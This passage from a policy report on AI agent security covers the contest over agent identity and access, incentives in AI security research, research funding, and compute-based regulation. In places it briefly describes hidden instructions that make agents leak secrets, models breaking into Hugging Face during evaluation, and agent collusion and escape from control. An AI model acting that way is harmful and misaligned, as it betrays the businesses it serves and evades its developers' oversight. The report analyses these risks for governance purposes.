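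The ruling does not oblige Amazon to admit agents. The judges noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and it soon did. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026) says Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

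Amazon's security complaint is that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse keeps such details in secure storage and cannot see passwords. Stored logins are dangerous because anyone who hijacked such an agent could shop in its users' names. But Amazon also made a commercial complaint, that agents bypass its personalised pages. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) places the dispute in a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer.

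Amazon earned more than $56 billion from advertising in 2024, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product may ignore the adverts. Perplexity argues that the lawsuit is meant to protect this income, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Amazon's spokesperson told Bloomberg that shopping agents should respect a business's decision not to take part. Yet Amazon has its own shopping agent, Buy for Me. In January 2026, small retailers complained that it had listed their products without permission, and Amazon replied that they could opt out.

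Better identification would probably not settle the dispute, because Amazon asked Meta to remove its agent from the store, not just to label it. If a website blocks every agent that identifies itself, honest operators lose business and others have a reason to disguise their agents as people, as Amazon accuses Perplexity of doing. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, accepts that websites need the power to exclude attackers but expects them to claim more power than that requires.

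### Cloudflare and the card networks

Cloudflare launched its signed-agent scheme in August 2025. It justified the scheme on security grounds, saying that bots can lie about their names and often share internet addresses with other users. Operators sign their agents' requests with Web Bot Auth and apply to join Cloudflare's list. Each website can then decide whether to admit the agents on the list. Early members included OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Block's Goose.

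The signature method is open, so other companies can check the same signatures, but Cloudflare controls its own list of verified bots. It also sells protection from bots, and in July 2025 it began testing a service that lets websites charge AI crawlers for access. The following month it removed Perplexity from the list, accusing it of disguising its crawlers to access websites that had refused them. Perplexity disputed this, but there was no outside appeal against the decision, which a private company had made and which affected access to many websites. Signing remains voluntary, and a year after the launch Reid and colleagues found that many agents had no verifiable identity.

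Visa and Mastercard both announced payment schemes for agents in April 2025. The security reason for these schemes is that a shop's fraud filter may not be able to tell a customer's agent from a thief's bot. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with Cloudflare and published in October, lets an approved agent sign its requests so the shop can recognise it. Google's rival protocol, AP2, adds a signed statement of what the buyer authorised. If the agent buys the wrong thing, the parties can compare the order with the statement.

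The card networks also want agents to keep paying by card. Few shoppers choose a payment method for the shop's benefit, but an agent could easily accept a $200 discount for paying by bank transfer, which would save the box-maker the $400 card fee. By the end of 2025 both networks had schemes for agent payments in use. Google offered its own, as did OpenAI together with the payments company Stripe. A shop may have to support several schemes, though those that use the same kind of signature are cheaper to combine.

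### Bank data in Europe

Europe has tried to settle the question of access by law. The PSD2 directive requires banks to let licensed companies read a customer's payment account, or make payments from it, if the customer agrees. National authorities license the companies, which identify themselves to banks with certificates from government-supervised issuers. Banks cannot charge them for basic access. The directive predates AI agents, but it is a working example of a law that requires businesses to give access to outsiders whose identity has been verified.

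In 2023 the European Commission proposed a similar right for savings, investments, pensions and insurance. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI's Back Door to Finance* that the Commission estimated the proposal would bring €4.6 billion to €12.4 billion a year in economic benefits, but now plans to withdraw it. Financial institutions had raised concerns about data security, confidentiality and cost. They also have a commercial interest in keeping the data closed, since an assistant with access to a customer's savings data can find a better rate elsewhere.

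In November 2026, Perplexity and the data company Plaid brought AI analysis of people's finances to 17 European countries, using existing access to accounts. For other accounts, an AI company will need each institution's agreement. Nolan, a commentator, expects large American companies to obtain these agreements more easily than small European ones, so a decision that banks defend partly on security grounds may strengthen the biggest technology firms. Something similar is already under way in the United States, where a court has suspended the rules on access to financial data and large banks are reportedly stopping agents from logging in to customers' accounts.

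Nolan accepts that the security concerns are legitimate, because an AI company may not have to meet the standards that a licensed firm does. Requiring the AI company to get a licence would address this more directly than letting each bank decide.

### NIST's work on agent standards

The US government has so far chosen to help industry write standards. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, asked for advice on securing agents. In February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

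Another part of NIST published a concept paper that month on how organisations could identify agents and control what they may do. The paper proposed testing existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, in a practical demonstration focused on agents inside organisations. The grocery chain could use the results to decide which files its buying agent may open. They would help less with an unknown agent that contacts the chain from outside.

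NIST's standards are voluntary for private companies, although government buyers and insurers often make such standards a condition of contracts or coverage. Taxpayers fund the agency's work, but the companies that can spare the most engineers are likely to influence the standards most. NIST did not propose to issue agent credentials itself. In August 2026 Reid and colleagues suggested that a government-funded standards body might be best placed to organise a shared identity system, and found that none had taken on that role.

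### Three ways to run agent identity

An open standard, competing registries and a public registry would each distribute power differently.

| Arrangement | Who gains most | Privacy lost | Security achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open standard, with each operator publishing its own keys | Small operators; companies that write the standard | Little beyond what each website sees | Prevents impersonation, but new identities are cheap |
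| Competing registries | Registries; large firms that can meet several sets of rules | Registries may see where agents go | Depends on the weakest registry that websites accept |
| Public registry | Small firms, if it is cheap; the state that runs it | A government could follow purchases across many sites | Links agents to responsible people, but stops at borders and gives attackers one main target |

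An open standard lets anyone who buys a web address publish keys. At $10 an address, an attacker can get 100 identities for $1,000, enough to flood a reputation system with false recommendations. Websites can also easily exclude honest newcomers by ignoring keys they do not recognise. Large, widely recognised operators would then gain more from the standard than its openness suggests.

Competing registries could charge for stronger checks, but they can also attract customers by being less strict, because the agent's operator chooses the registry and the website bears the loss if the check is poor. Preventing this would require somebody to reject registries with poor checks, as browser makers reject certificates from issuers that don't meet their standards. Cloudflare and the card networks are the obvious candidates, but both have products to sell, which could influence which registries they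 accept.

A public registry could serve firms that would be unprofitable for any private registry to serve. Hadfield and Koh point out that companies already have to register with a state before they can sue or be sued there. They say one option is to link every agent that makes contracts to a legally responsible person or firm. They also describe how China's Qin state imposed surnames on its people to make them easier to tax and conscript. A registry built to trace harmful agents could likewise be used to monitor what people buy.

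Whoever runs a registry also has to decide how long to keep its records. If they delete records quickly, a dishonest operator gets a fresh start. If they keep records forever, one accidental breach of contract could exclude an agent permanently, and buyers may favour a few agents with long, clean histories, which makes it harder for new ones to enter the market.

Europe's rules for payment accounts could be a model for sharing control between public and private bodies. Public authorities license companies, supervised private firms issue the certificates, and banks must give access to any company that holds one. For agents, the licence requirements could depend on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that only compares prices might need no more than a published key, while one that can spend $20,000 would have to name a responsible company. Websites could still refuse an agent that attacked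 them, but they would have to give a reason that someone else could review.

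## Which defences researchers are paid and rewarded to study

Some problems with agent identity, such as how to cancel the credentials of an agent that runs for months, still need research. Researchers choose problems partly by what will get them published and funded. Most academic work on AI security aims to protect AI models and their data from attack. Taxpayers, charities and AI developers fund this work, and anyone can use the published results.

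### More attacks than defences

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted the papers that show how to break AI systems and those that show how to protect them. The main sample came from the bibliographies of 16 systematic reviews on topics from speech recognition to jailbreaks. A paper counted as an attack if its main contribution was a way to exploit a weakness, and as a defence if it prevented, detected or limited such attacks, or certified that a system could resist them. Zhang classified each paper from its title and the review's description, and read the abstract if still unsure. Zhang excluded surveys, datasets and papers with no dominant contribution.

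The reviews cited 644 different attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 (189 to 90) at security conferences and journals, and 1.12 to 1 (332 to 297) at AI conferences and journals. All four leading security conferences had more attack papers than defence papers, with the highest ratio, 3.5 to 1, at USENIX Security. NeurIPS and three other large AI conferences had slightly more defence papers, but computer vision conferences had far more attack papers. The gap opened around 2016 and was widest in 2021. It has narrowed since, but Zhang thinks this is probably because reviews take years to catch up with new papers.

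The overall ratio depends heavily on the choice of reviews. One review, on attacks by people who can query a model but cannot see inside it, cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers. Another, on mathematical guarantees that small changes to an input will not change a model's answer, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Before Zhang removed duplicates, the 16 reviews together cited 1.40 attack papers per defence paper. Removing the first of these two reviews lowers that figure to 1.10, and removing the second raises it to 1.92. Eleven of the 16 reviews cite more attacks than defences, so the finding that attacks outnumber defences is more reliable than the size of the ratio.

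Zhang also reports an average of 2.15 attack papers per defence paper across 21 further surveys, which probably overstates the gap. Averaging ratios gives extra weight to attack-heavy surveys. For example, a survey with two attacks per defence and another with two defences per attack balance out, but their ratios of 2 and 0.5 average 1.25. The average also omits a survey with 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers. Adding up the papers in every survey for which Zhang lists both counts gives 641 attacks and 442 defences, or 1.45 to 1.

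The labels "attack" and "defence" can also hide whose security a paper protects. Zhang classes tools that defeat facial recognition as attacks because they make an AI system fail, but someone who uses one to avoid being tracked would call it a defence. The reviews mostly cover weaknesses in individual models or their training, so they show what the wider field rewards, but not how many defences exist for networks of agents that belong to different firms.

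### Why attacks are easier to publish

Zhang's main explanation is that an attack needs to succeed only once, while a defence must work in general. To publish an attack on the grocery chain's buying agent, a researcher might only need to show that a hidden line of text made it reveal its price ceiling. To publish a defence, the researcher would have to persuade reviewers that it works on many models and against attackers who know about it and adapt, and that the agent can still buy boxes effectively.

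Suppose a researcher tries an attack on 20 systems and has an independent 10% chance of breaking each. The chance that at least one attempt works is 88%. A colleague's defence that faces 20 attacks with the same odds has a 12% chance of surviving them all. The attack paper is therefore more likely to succeed than the defence paper, even though each attempt usually fails.

Researchers often test attacks under conditions that favour the attacker. In federated learning, for example, several parties train a shared model without pooling their data, and an attacker may try to reconstruct the data from the updates the parties send. Such attacks often work best when each update is based on a single example, which is rare in practice.

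Every new model gives attackers a new target, and a known attack on a new target may count as a research contribution. Defences are harder to maintain. One that protects against tampering may weaken privacy, and a later attack may break it. Some also cost more than a university can afford. A university laboratory can use off-the-shelf equipment to copy a neural network by measuring the physical signals a chip gives off, but it cannot redesign the chip to prevent this. Companies that can redesign chips may keep their defences secret, which makes defences look rarer in the literature than they are.

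These explanations are plausible, but Zhang draws them mostly from comments in the reviews and does not compare how often conferences accept each kind of paper. Conferences may be rejecting good defences, or researchers may be submitting fewer of them. A conference that wanted more defence papers would need to know which is happening, because changing the reviewing rules would do little about a shortage of submissions.

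### Would more defence papers help?

One objection is that researchers have to understand threats before they can defend against them. Zhang accepts this for new areas but finds it less convincing for areas that researchers have studied for years, particularly since the gap widened as the field matured. Multi-agent security is so new that it may be right for most of its papers to be about attacks for now. An attack paper can also improve security directly if it leads the vendor to fix the flaw.

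Another objection is that good defences already exist, but companies don't use them because they are slow, expensive or hard to fit into existing systems. More papers would not help, but engineers who adapt and maintain the defences would. Zhang partly agrees, but replies that defences kept inside companies do not add to shared knowledge of what works. The paper leaves open how to change the incentives.

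### What security leaders would do first

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society which projects matter most. Several of the researchers work at Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI developers, and several others work at RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. The researchers use "AI security" broadly, to include protecting AI models from theft, defending software with AI and containing harmful agents. Much of the agenda aims to protect the largest AI developers from foreign governments.

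Five interviews helped to produce a list of 60 possible projects, which later grew to 68. Fourteen workshop participants, half of them from industry, rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 and took the average. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would need, and the researchers counted existing projects with the same aim. They then calculated

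*cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing projects + 1))*

The conversion strongly favours projects that a few people rate very highly. A project that everyone rated 4 would score 10, while one rated 5 by half the group and 3 by the other half would score 50.5, higher than any project's actual score. The cost-effectiveness formula also assumes that all projects with the same aim contribute equally, so a project in a crowded field scores badly even if the existing projects are failing.

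The table shows the four projects with the highest importance scores, followed by the five with the highest cost-effectiveness scores.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Author's firm that could gain, as disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.9 | 0.18 | None |
| Government sharing of intelligence with AI developers | 46.8 | 0.14 | None |
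| Permission frameworks for agents | 46.0 | 0.03 | Watertight AI |
| Confidential computing, which protects models while they run | 42.7 | 0.02 | None |
| Public hub of security guidance and tools | 8.8 | 2.29 | None |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.8 | 1.74 | Irregular |
| Specifications for top-level red-teaming | 18.0 | 1.27 | Irregular |
| Plans for responding to incidents | 11.5 | 1.00 | None |
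| Risk management framework for agents | 33.1 | 0.84 | Watertight AI |

Red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, has the third-highest score for cost-effectiveness. It ranks second in the published list of cost-effective projects because the list leaves out auditing, which already appears among the most important projects. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* does name assessment protocols among the most cost-effective.

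### The authors' commercial interests

Gekker and colleagues disclose these interests in detail. Three of them work for Irregular, including two co-founders who own shares in it. Irregular sells red-teaming, evaluations and audits, so it could gain if the recommendations on red-teaming, auditing, standards and public-private partnerships are adopted. Its staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents. The disclosure does not cover Palo Alto Networks, which employs another author and also sells protection for AI.

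RAND had the paper reviewed by people with no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect. It gave them the full disclosure beforehand and asked whether the method could favour the authors with conflicts of interest and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. This is more scrutiny than most industry reports receive, though RAND staff also helped to write the paper.

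A national deterrence strategy ranked first, though neither firm sells one, which is some evidence that the firms did not simply favour their own products. But its lead is tiny. With at most 14 people rating each project, one person changing a 4 to a 5 would add at least 6.4 points, more than the gap between first and fifth place. The strategy would also benefit Irregular's customers, because the government would bear the cost of deterring thieves from stealing AI developers' models.

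Four of the ten projects with the highest cost-effectiveness scores match the two firms' disclosed interests, as do four of the ten with the highest importance scores. Whether four is more than chance would produce depends on how many of all 68 projects match. Ten projects picked at random would include about four matches if 27 of the 68 matched, but only about one if seven did. Even a clear excess would not prove bias, because people often start companies to work on problems they already think are important. The comparison also cannot detect bias in how the researchers chose the participants, whom they found largely through professional networks, or in which projects reached the list.

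*Expert Survey* offers a useful check on Gekker and colleagues' list from a different group of people. It asked 53 experts about 105 technical research areas, and they rated better oversight of agents and testing for dangerous capabilities, including hacking, among the most promising. Watertight sells such oversight and Irregular sells such tests, so interest in this work extends beyond the workshop. The survey covered safety as well as security and left out policy, so it cannot confirm the order of the list.

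The details of a recommendation may affect competition more than its rank does. Gekker and colleagues suggest that red-teaming specifications state how many person-years of expert work a test needs, and that someone develop criteria for approving elite testing firms in advance. There is a good reason for both, because vague rules would let an AI developer buy a cheap test and claim to be secure. But a minimum amount of work guarantees revenue for testers, and an approved list could shut out new competitors. A body with no testing business could write the specification, which would avoid most of this conflict of interest.

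It might struggle to find staff. *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, a forum post, predicts that a policy organisation such as RAND will set a goal, an AI developer or a start-up such as Irregular will build the solution, and sales, standards or regulation will then spread it. The field is so small that many of the people who understand a problem well enough to write the rules also sell the solution.

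### Who funds research on interacting agents

The largest programme devoted to this subject is publicly funded, through the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) describes a £49.8 million effort to build tools that let agents deal securely with agents they have no reason to trust. Projects to build tools can receive £200,000 to £2 million and research projects £100,000 to £3 million, while three new research centres are to receive about £2 million to £3 million each. ARIA wants to move from red-teaming towards provable guarantees, such as a proof that, under stated assumptions, the grocery chain's agent cannot reveal its price ceiling. Teams normally have to release their software under open licences, so firms that contributed nothing can use it too.

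ARIA is also building an Arena, with an initial prize pool of £8 million. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the Arena will open in early 2027 as a physical space in Britain where agents run small organisations, make payments and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA plans to score agents on how well they complete their tasks and keep to their security rules. Winners will have to publish their agents to collect their prizes.

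This could reduce the disadvantage that Zhang describes, because a defender in the Arena only has to do better than the other defenders against the same attacks, not show that the defence works everywhere. But teams may design agents to resist only the attacks they expect to meet there. Paying red teams to invent new attacks should help, though thieves targeting a real company may still try harder than contestants.

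The other dedicated source of funding is a joint call for up to $10 million. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) lists realistic testbeds, the behaviour of large groups of agents, the protocols that agents use for identity and reputation, and methods of oversight as its research areas. The full amount would fund ten projects at the $1 million maximum or 33 at $300,000. That total is less than 0.4% of what Gartner expects companies to spend on securing AI in 2026.

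The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* requires applicants to explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem they propose to work on. For-profit companies may join a project but not lead one. These rules direct funding towards public goods, which firms tend to underfund.

Some of the terms could still favour quick results. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy that manages the call, normally pays for long projects one year at a time and reviews progress before paying again. A researcher working on a new attack may have something to show after six months, while one trying to prove a protocol secure may have nothing until the end. Google also has a stake in the results, because it created the A2A protocol and the call funds stress tests of such infrastructure. Having several independent funders gives some protection to researchers who find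 embarrassing flaws in A2A, though they may want Google's money again.

Smaller grants help train researchers. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, reports that the Cooperative AI Foundation began with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures and pays its doctoral fellows up to $40,000 a year for living expenses. The foundation chose 14 fellows from 240 applicants for 2026, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. One will study how agents coordinate covertly, and another will build decoy agents that test whether others are willing to collude. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* also covers multi-agent security, but the institute is shifting its focus and plans to fund only a few exceptional projects.

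Larger sums go to AI safety in general. Granted AI (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend, grew from £15 million to £27 million, with £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft also support it. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes another fund, paid for by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies, which will spend its remaining money on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles. Neither fund is specifically for research on interacting agents. AI developers that contribute gain legitimacy and research they can use, at a small cost.

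Some support comes as computing power instead of money. DARPA (2026), the American defence research agency, describes a programme called AI Forge that gives university researchers access to advanced models and the computers needed to study them. The military and intelligence agencies help set the programme's priorities, along with researchers.

### Problems with and without funders

| Problem | Support from these programmes |
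|---|---|
| Realistic places to test interacting agents | ARIA; the $10 million call |
| Secure negotiation between agents of different owners | ARIA |
| Collusion and other failures that appear only in groups | The $10 million call; Cooperative AI Foundation fellowships |
| Weaknesses in identity and reputation systems | The $10 million call |
| Bringing new tools into everyday use | ARIA expects to invite proposals in mid-2027 |
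| Long-term running of shared services | None |
| Unequal access to agents and concentration of power | Excluded from the $10 million call |
| Legal and economic questions | Excluded from the $10 million call unless the work has a technical element |

Permission frameworks for agents attract funding despite a low cost-effectiveness score. ARIA pays for tools that turn a user's vague wishes into precise security rules, which such a framework would need. The public hub of guidance and tools has the highest score, but it would be hard to present as original research, and someone would have to keep it up to date for years.

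Shared services have the same difficulty. ARIA's first projects last up to 18 months and those in the joint call up to two years, but a registry of agents needs staff for as long as anyone relies on it. The joint call also excludes projects that simply apply standard identity methods to agents, according to Granted AI. That is sensible for a research fund, but it means an engineer who wanted to run a dependable registry would have to look elsewhere for funding, even though a researcher could win a grant to find a new weakness in one.

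It is harder to tell why the call excludes power concentration. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes technical work on who can deploy powerful agents as a separate agenda. Google, which helps fund the call, could lose from research into whether a few companies control too much of the market. But the exclusion is not evidence that Google asked for it, since a $10 million fund has to leave most subjects out.

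Funders also put little coordinated money into measuring the harm that attacks cause. A white paper by the Paris Peace Forum (2026) and the AI safety organisation CeSIA describes trusted evidence on AI-enabled cyber risk as a public good and calls current investment fragmented. The two organisations lead an initiative to coordinate this funding, so they have an interest in making that case. Still, insurers have too few claims to price cover for agents, and a researcher who wanted to help would need records of attacks and losses from many companies. The grocery chain could supply some of those records, but it would have to admit that its agent had leaked a price.

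## How governments decide what counts as AI security

Governments, like insurers, have few records to work from, so officials tend to base AI rules on things they can count. In most of these rules, security means national security: stopping people from using AI to make weapons or attack vital services, and stopping AI systems from escaping their developers' control. AI developers and chipmakers pay most of the compliance costs, and taxpayers pay the inspectors.

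Rules based on things that can be counted, such as chips, have practical advantages. A company has to know in advance whether a rule applies to it, an inspector has to be able to check, and the government may have to defend its decision in court. A customs officer can count the chips in a crate, but to judge the danger from a grocery chain's agent, a box-maker's agent and a freight server, somebody would have to run all three together, and the results would be open to dispute.

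Testing also needs staff. OpenAI has proposed a framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate leading models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that CAISI could not block a model's release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If five developers each released three models a year and CAISI could finish only eight evaluations, seven models would be released without a finished evaluation.

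### Why compute came to stand for danger

Governments usually count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces how this number came to be used as a measure of danger. Researchers at Baidu and OpenAI had found that models improved predictably as they grew and trained on more data, and compute combined size and data in one figure. Others reported abilities that appeared suddenly in larger models, which made it natural to fear that a developer would train a model large enough to gain dangerous ones.

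Ben Buchanan, who later advised the Biden White House on AI, based a strategy on these findings. He argued that of the three inputs to AI (data, algorithms and compute), compute gave the United States the most durable advantage, because few places make advanced chips and governments can license their export.

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they would reach that number in about 145 days. The order justified the threshold by what such models might do, such as helping novices make biological weapons or automating cyberattacks, but it used the amount of computation in training to decide which models were covered. Gupta and Reddie argue that limiting compute gradually became the goal because nobody had defined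 the harm precisely enough to test for it.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state law still uses its computing threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### From security rule to trade deal

The chip diffusion rule of January 2025 applied the same thinking to the whole world. Close allies could buy advanced chips easily, countries such as China could not buy them at all, and most others received quotas. The rule also restricted exports of the most compute-intensive models. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. Gupta and Reddie point out that the department's reasons were the burden on American industry and the damage to diplomacy.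 The department did not argue that the misuse the rule was meant to prevent had become less likely.

In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the government received 25% of the revenue. The following month, the Commerce Department began considering such exports case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. If Nvidia sold 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, the government would collect $750 million from sales it had previously treated as a threat. That revenue gives officials a reason to see less danger in the next sale. Congress is still debating chip controls. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in November for three bills to tighten them.

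Gupta and Reddie attribute these reversals to the lack of an agreed definition of "weaponization" that would have required officials to produce evidence. That seems only partly right, because a new president can withdraw a predecessor's rule no matter how precise it is. But a clear definition would at least have made officials say which military uses of the H200 they had considered and why they accepted the risk.

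Gupta and Reddie argue that the gains go to companies that already own a lot of computing infrastructure. These companies can afford the reporting, the secure buildings and the staff to deal with evaluators. They also hold much of the evidence about advanced models, which gives them influence over what officials treat as a risk. Smaller laboratories and public-interest researchers lose because they often cannot afford the same reporting, buildings and staff. Poorer countries lose because restrictions on chips can leave them renting AI from abroad. Many people in those countries also live with imported surveillance systems, which the rules do not cover because they need little compute.

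The argument is stronger for countries than for small laboratories, because a quota on chips directly limits what a country can build, while a laboratory that stays far below 10^26 operations has nothing to report.

### The case for counting compute

Defenders of compute rules reply that compute is measurable and scarce, and that limits on it can be enforced. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts by multiplying the number of chips by their useful speed and the running time. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and chips have to be physically shipped across borders, while an algorithm can be emailed.

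Gupta and Reddie give examples of dangerous or advanced systems that compute rules miss, though they do not call compute irrelevant. Ukraine's military runs targeting models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200 chip. Models trained on Zhousidun, a Chinese-origin dataset, learn to recognise radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Chinese companies trained the language models Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1 on chips that complied with export rules.

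The military examples show that a compute limit cannot cover every weapon, but the 2023 order mainly targeted other dangers. Compute still seems to matter for hacking, since the strongest hacking models of 2026 came from some of the companies with the most computing power. Britain's AI Security Institute also found that leading Chinese models lag behind, which fits the view that chip controls delay a capability, though differences in skill, money and data could also explain the lag.

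Gupta and Reddie would keep thresholds but base them on tests of what systems can do. CAISI would design the tests, and a secure public computing centre would run them. If a test showed that ordinary chips were enough to find software flaws automatically, the Commerce Department would have to update its thresholds. This would tie the rules to the harm, but it could become very expensive because millions of people use ordinary chips for harmless purposes. A government that followed the evidence would have to either restrict those chips or admit that chip controls no longer worked for that danger. Gupta and Reddie also acknowledge that companies could train their systems to pass the tests, and that a central testing body could become a bottleneck.

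### What a limit on one model misses

A model's training compute does not change with the number of copies in use. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the American threshold, and 5,000 businesses each run 100 agents on it. The training compute that the regulator counts is the same for these 500,000 agents as it would be for one. Suppose also that a hidden instruction succeeds against one agent in a thousand. A tester who tried it 100 times would have about a 90% chance of never seeing it succeed, but if all 500,000 agents read it, about 500 would obey.

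Adding up the compute of different models would not solve the problem either. Ten separate models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations each would total twice the threshold of 10^26, but they endanger each other only if they are connected. The weaker model in the earlier experiment, where two models wrote vulnerable code together, was a version of Llama 2. Training even the largest Llama 2 model took less than 1% of the threshold, so including it would add little to the total.

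Large models can also do harm as a group, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face. A compute threshold could have covered those models, but a test before release would have come too late, because the break-in happened while OpenAI was still evaluating them. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposal would help by applying the rules to companies, for example those that spend more than a set amount a year on AI research or compute, and examining how they work. An inspector could then ask whether a company monitors its own tests. Such a rule would still not cover the grocery chain, however many agents it ran.

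Regulators could instead measure things closer to the danger, such as how many outside parties an agent can write to or how much money it can move. These numbers are harder to verify than a chip shipment, and a company can change them quickly. Gupta and Reddie's tests would cover only some of the dangers, since they focus on weapons and largely leave out civilian harms such as price-fixing between agents.

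### What different governments lead firms to build

The US government influences AI security partly as a customer. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to remove obstacles to using AI, and that August OpenAI and Anthropic each offered them its products for $1. Cloud products that hold government data generally have to pass a security review called FedRAMP, which mainly protects that data. Suppliers therefore have more reason to build secure hosting and tools for administrators than to limit the harm an agency's AI agent could do to people outside the agency.

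A government customer can also use a security label to bargain with a supplier. In early 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was about permitted uses, whereas "supply-chain risk" suggests that an enemy might tamper with a product.

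The EU regulates leading models more directly. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The provider must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that do not comply. Developers therefore build evaluations and guard their model files. Under the Act's code of practice, they are also expected to consider whether their models might collude or clash with others, but no provider can test its model against every agent it will meet. The Act also regulates particular high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, but not buying cardboard boxes, so nobody has a duty to check how the grocery chain's agent and the box-maker's agent behave together.

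In January 2026, Singapore's government published a framework for organisations that use AI agents. It advises them to limit each agent's access to tools and data, make named people accountable, and test agents both separately and together. This advice favours permission systems, approval steps and monitoring, and it addresses multi-agent risk more directly than a compute threshold does. But the framework is voluntary, so companies have less reason to follow the parts that mainly protect others.

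The framework that Reid and colleagues wrote for the Australian government in 2026 starts from the connections between agents. It gives firms reason to build shared identity systems, message records and controls that work across company boundaries. The grocery chain would need these tools to trace its leaked price, but they would be of little use until its suppliers adopted them too. The framework includes no penalty. Australia's planned AI safety regulator could add one, though its early plans focused on developers and prompt reporting. The US standards agency's work on agent identity is narrower than the Australian framework.

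### The American dispute of autumn 2026

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. Amodei gave the Hugging Face break-in as one of two reasons, and warned that a similar but more capable group of agents might, within six to 12 months, take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei wanted outside evaluators working inside AI companies with access like an employee's, common limits among companies in democracies, and talks with China.

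David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, replied that Anthropic could slow down without anyone's permission (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). He also dismissed the fears as "becoming a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Sacks overlooks the externality, because a company that slows down alone bears the whole cost while its rivals carry on and the public remains exposed to their agents. If the companies agreed to slow down together, they might break competition law.

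On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Stanciuc (2026) describes its terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court. Evaluators could take payment from the developers they checked, as long as the amount did not depend on the result. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

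The $1 billion threshold suits a single disaster better than many small losses. If a poisoned server cost 200,000 companies $4,000 each, the total would be $800 million, so the government could not use this power even if it foresaw the damage.

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the two had negotiated for months and that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model helped persuade Trahan to support a bill. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft was weaker.

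| Subject | How Anthropic's draft differed from the FRONTIER Act | Who gains from the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | They could certify themselves, with no licence or standards | Developers; the least demanding evaluators |
| Blocking a model | Much harder, with the court giving no deference to the government or evaluators | Developers |
| State powers | States and their courts could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Developers |
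| Company security, escaped models and automated AI research | Stronger provisions | The public |

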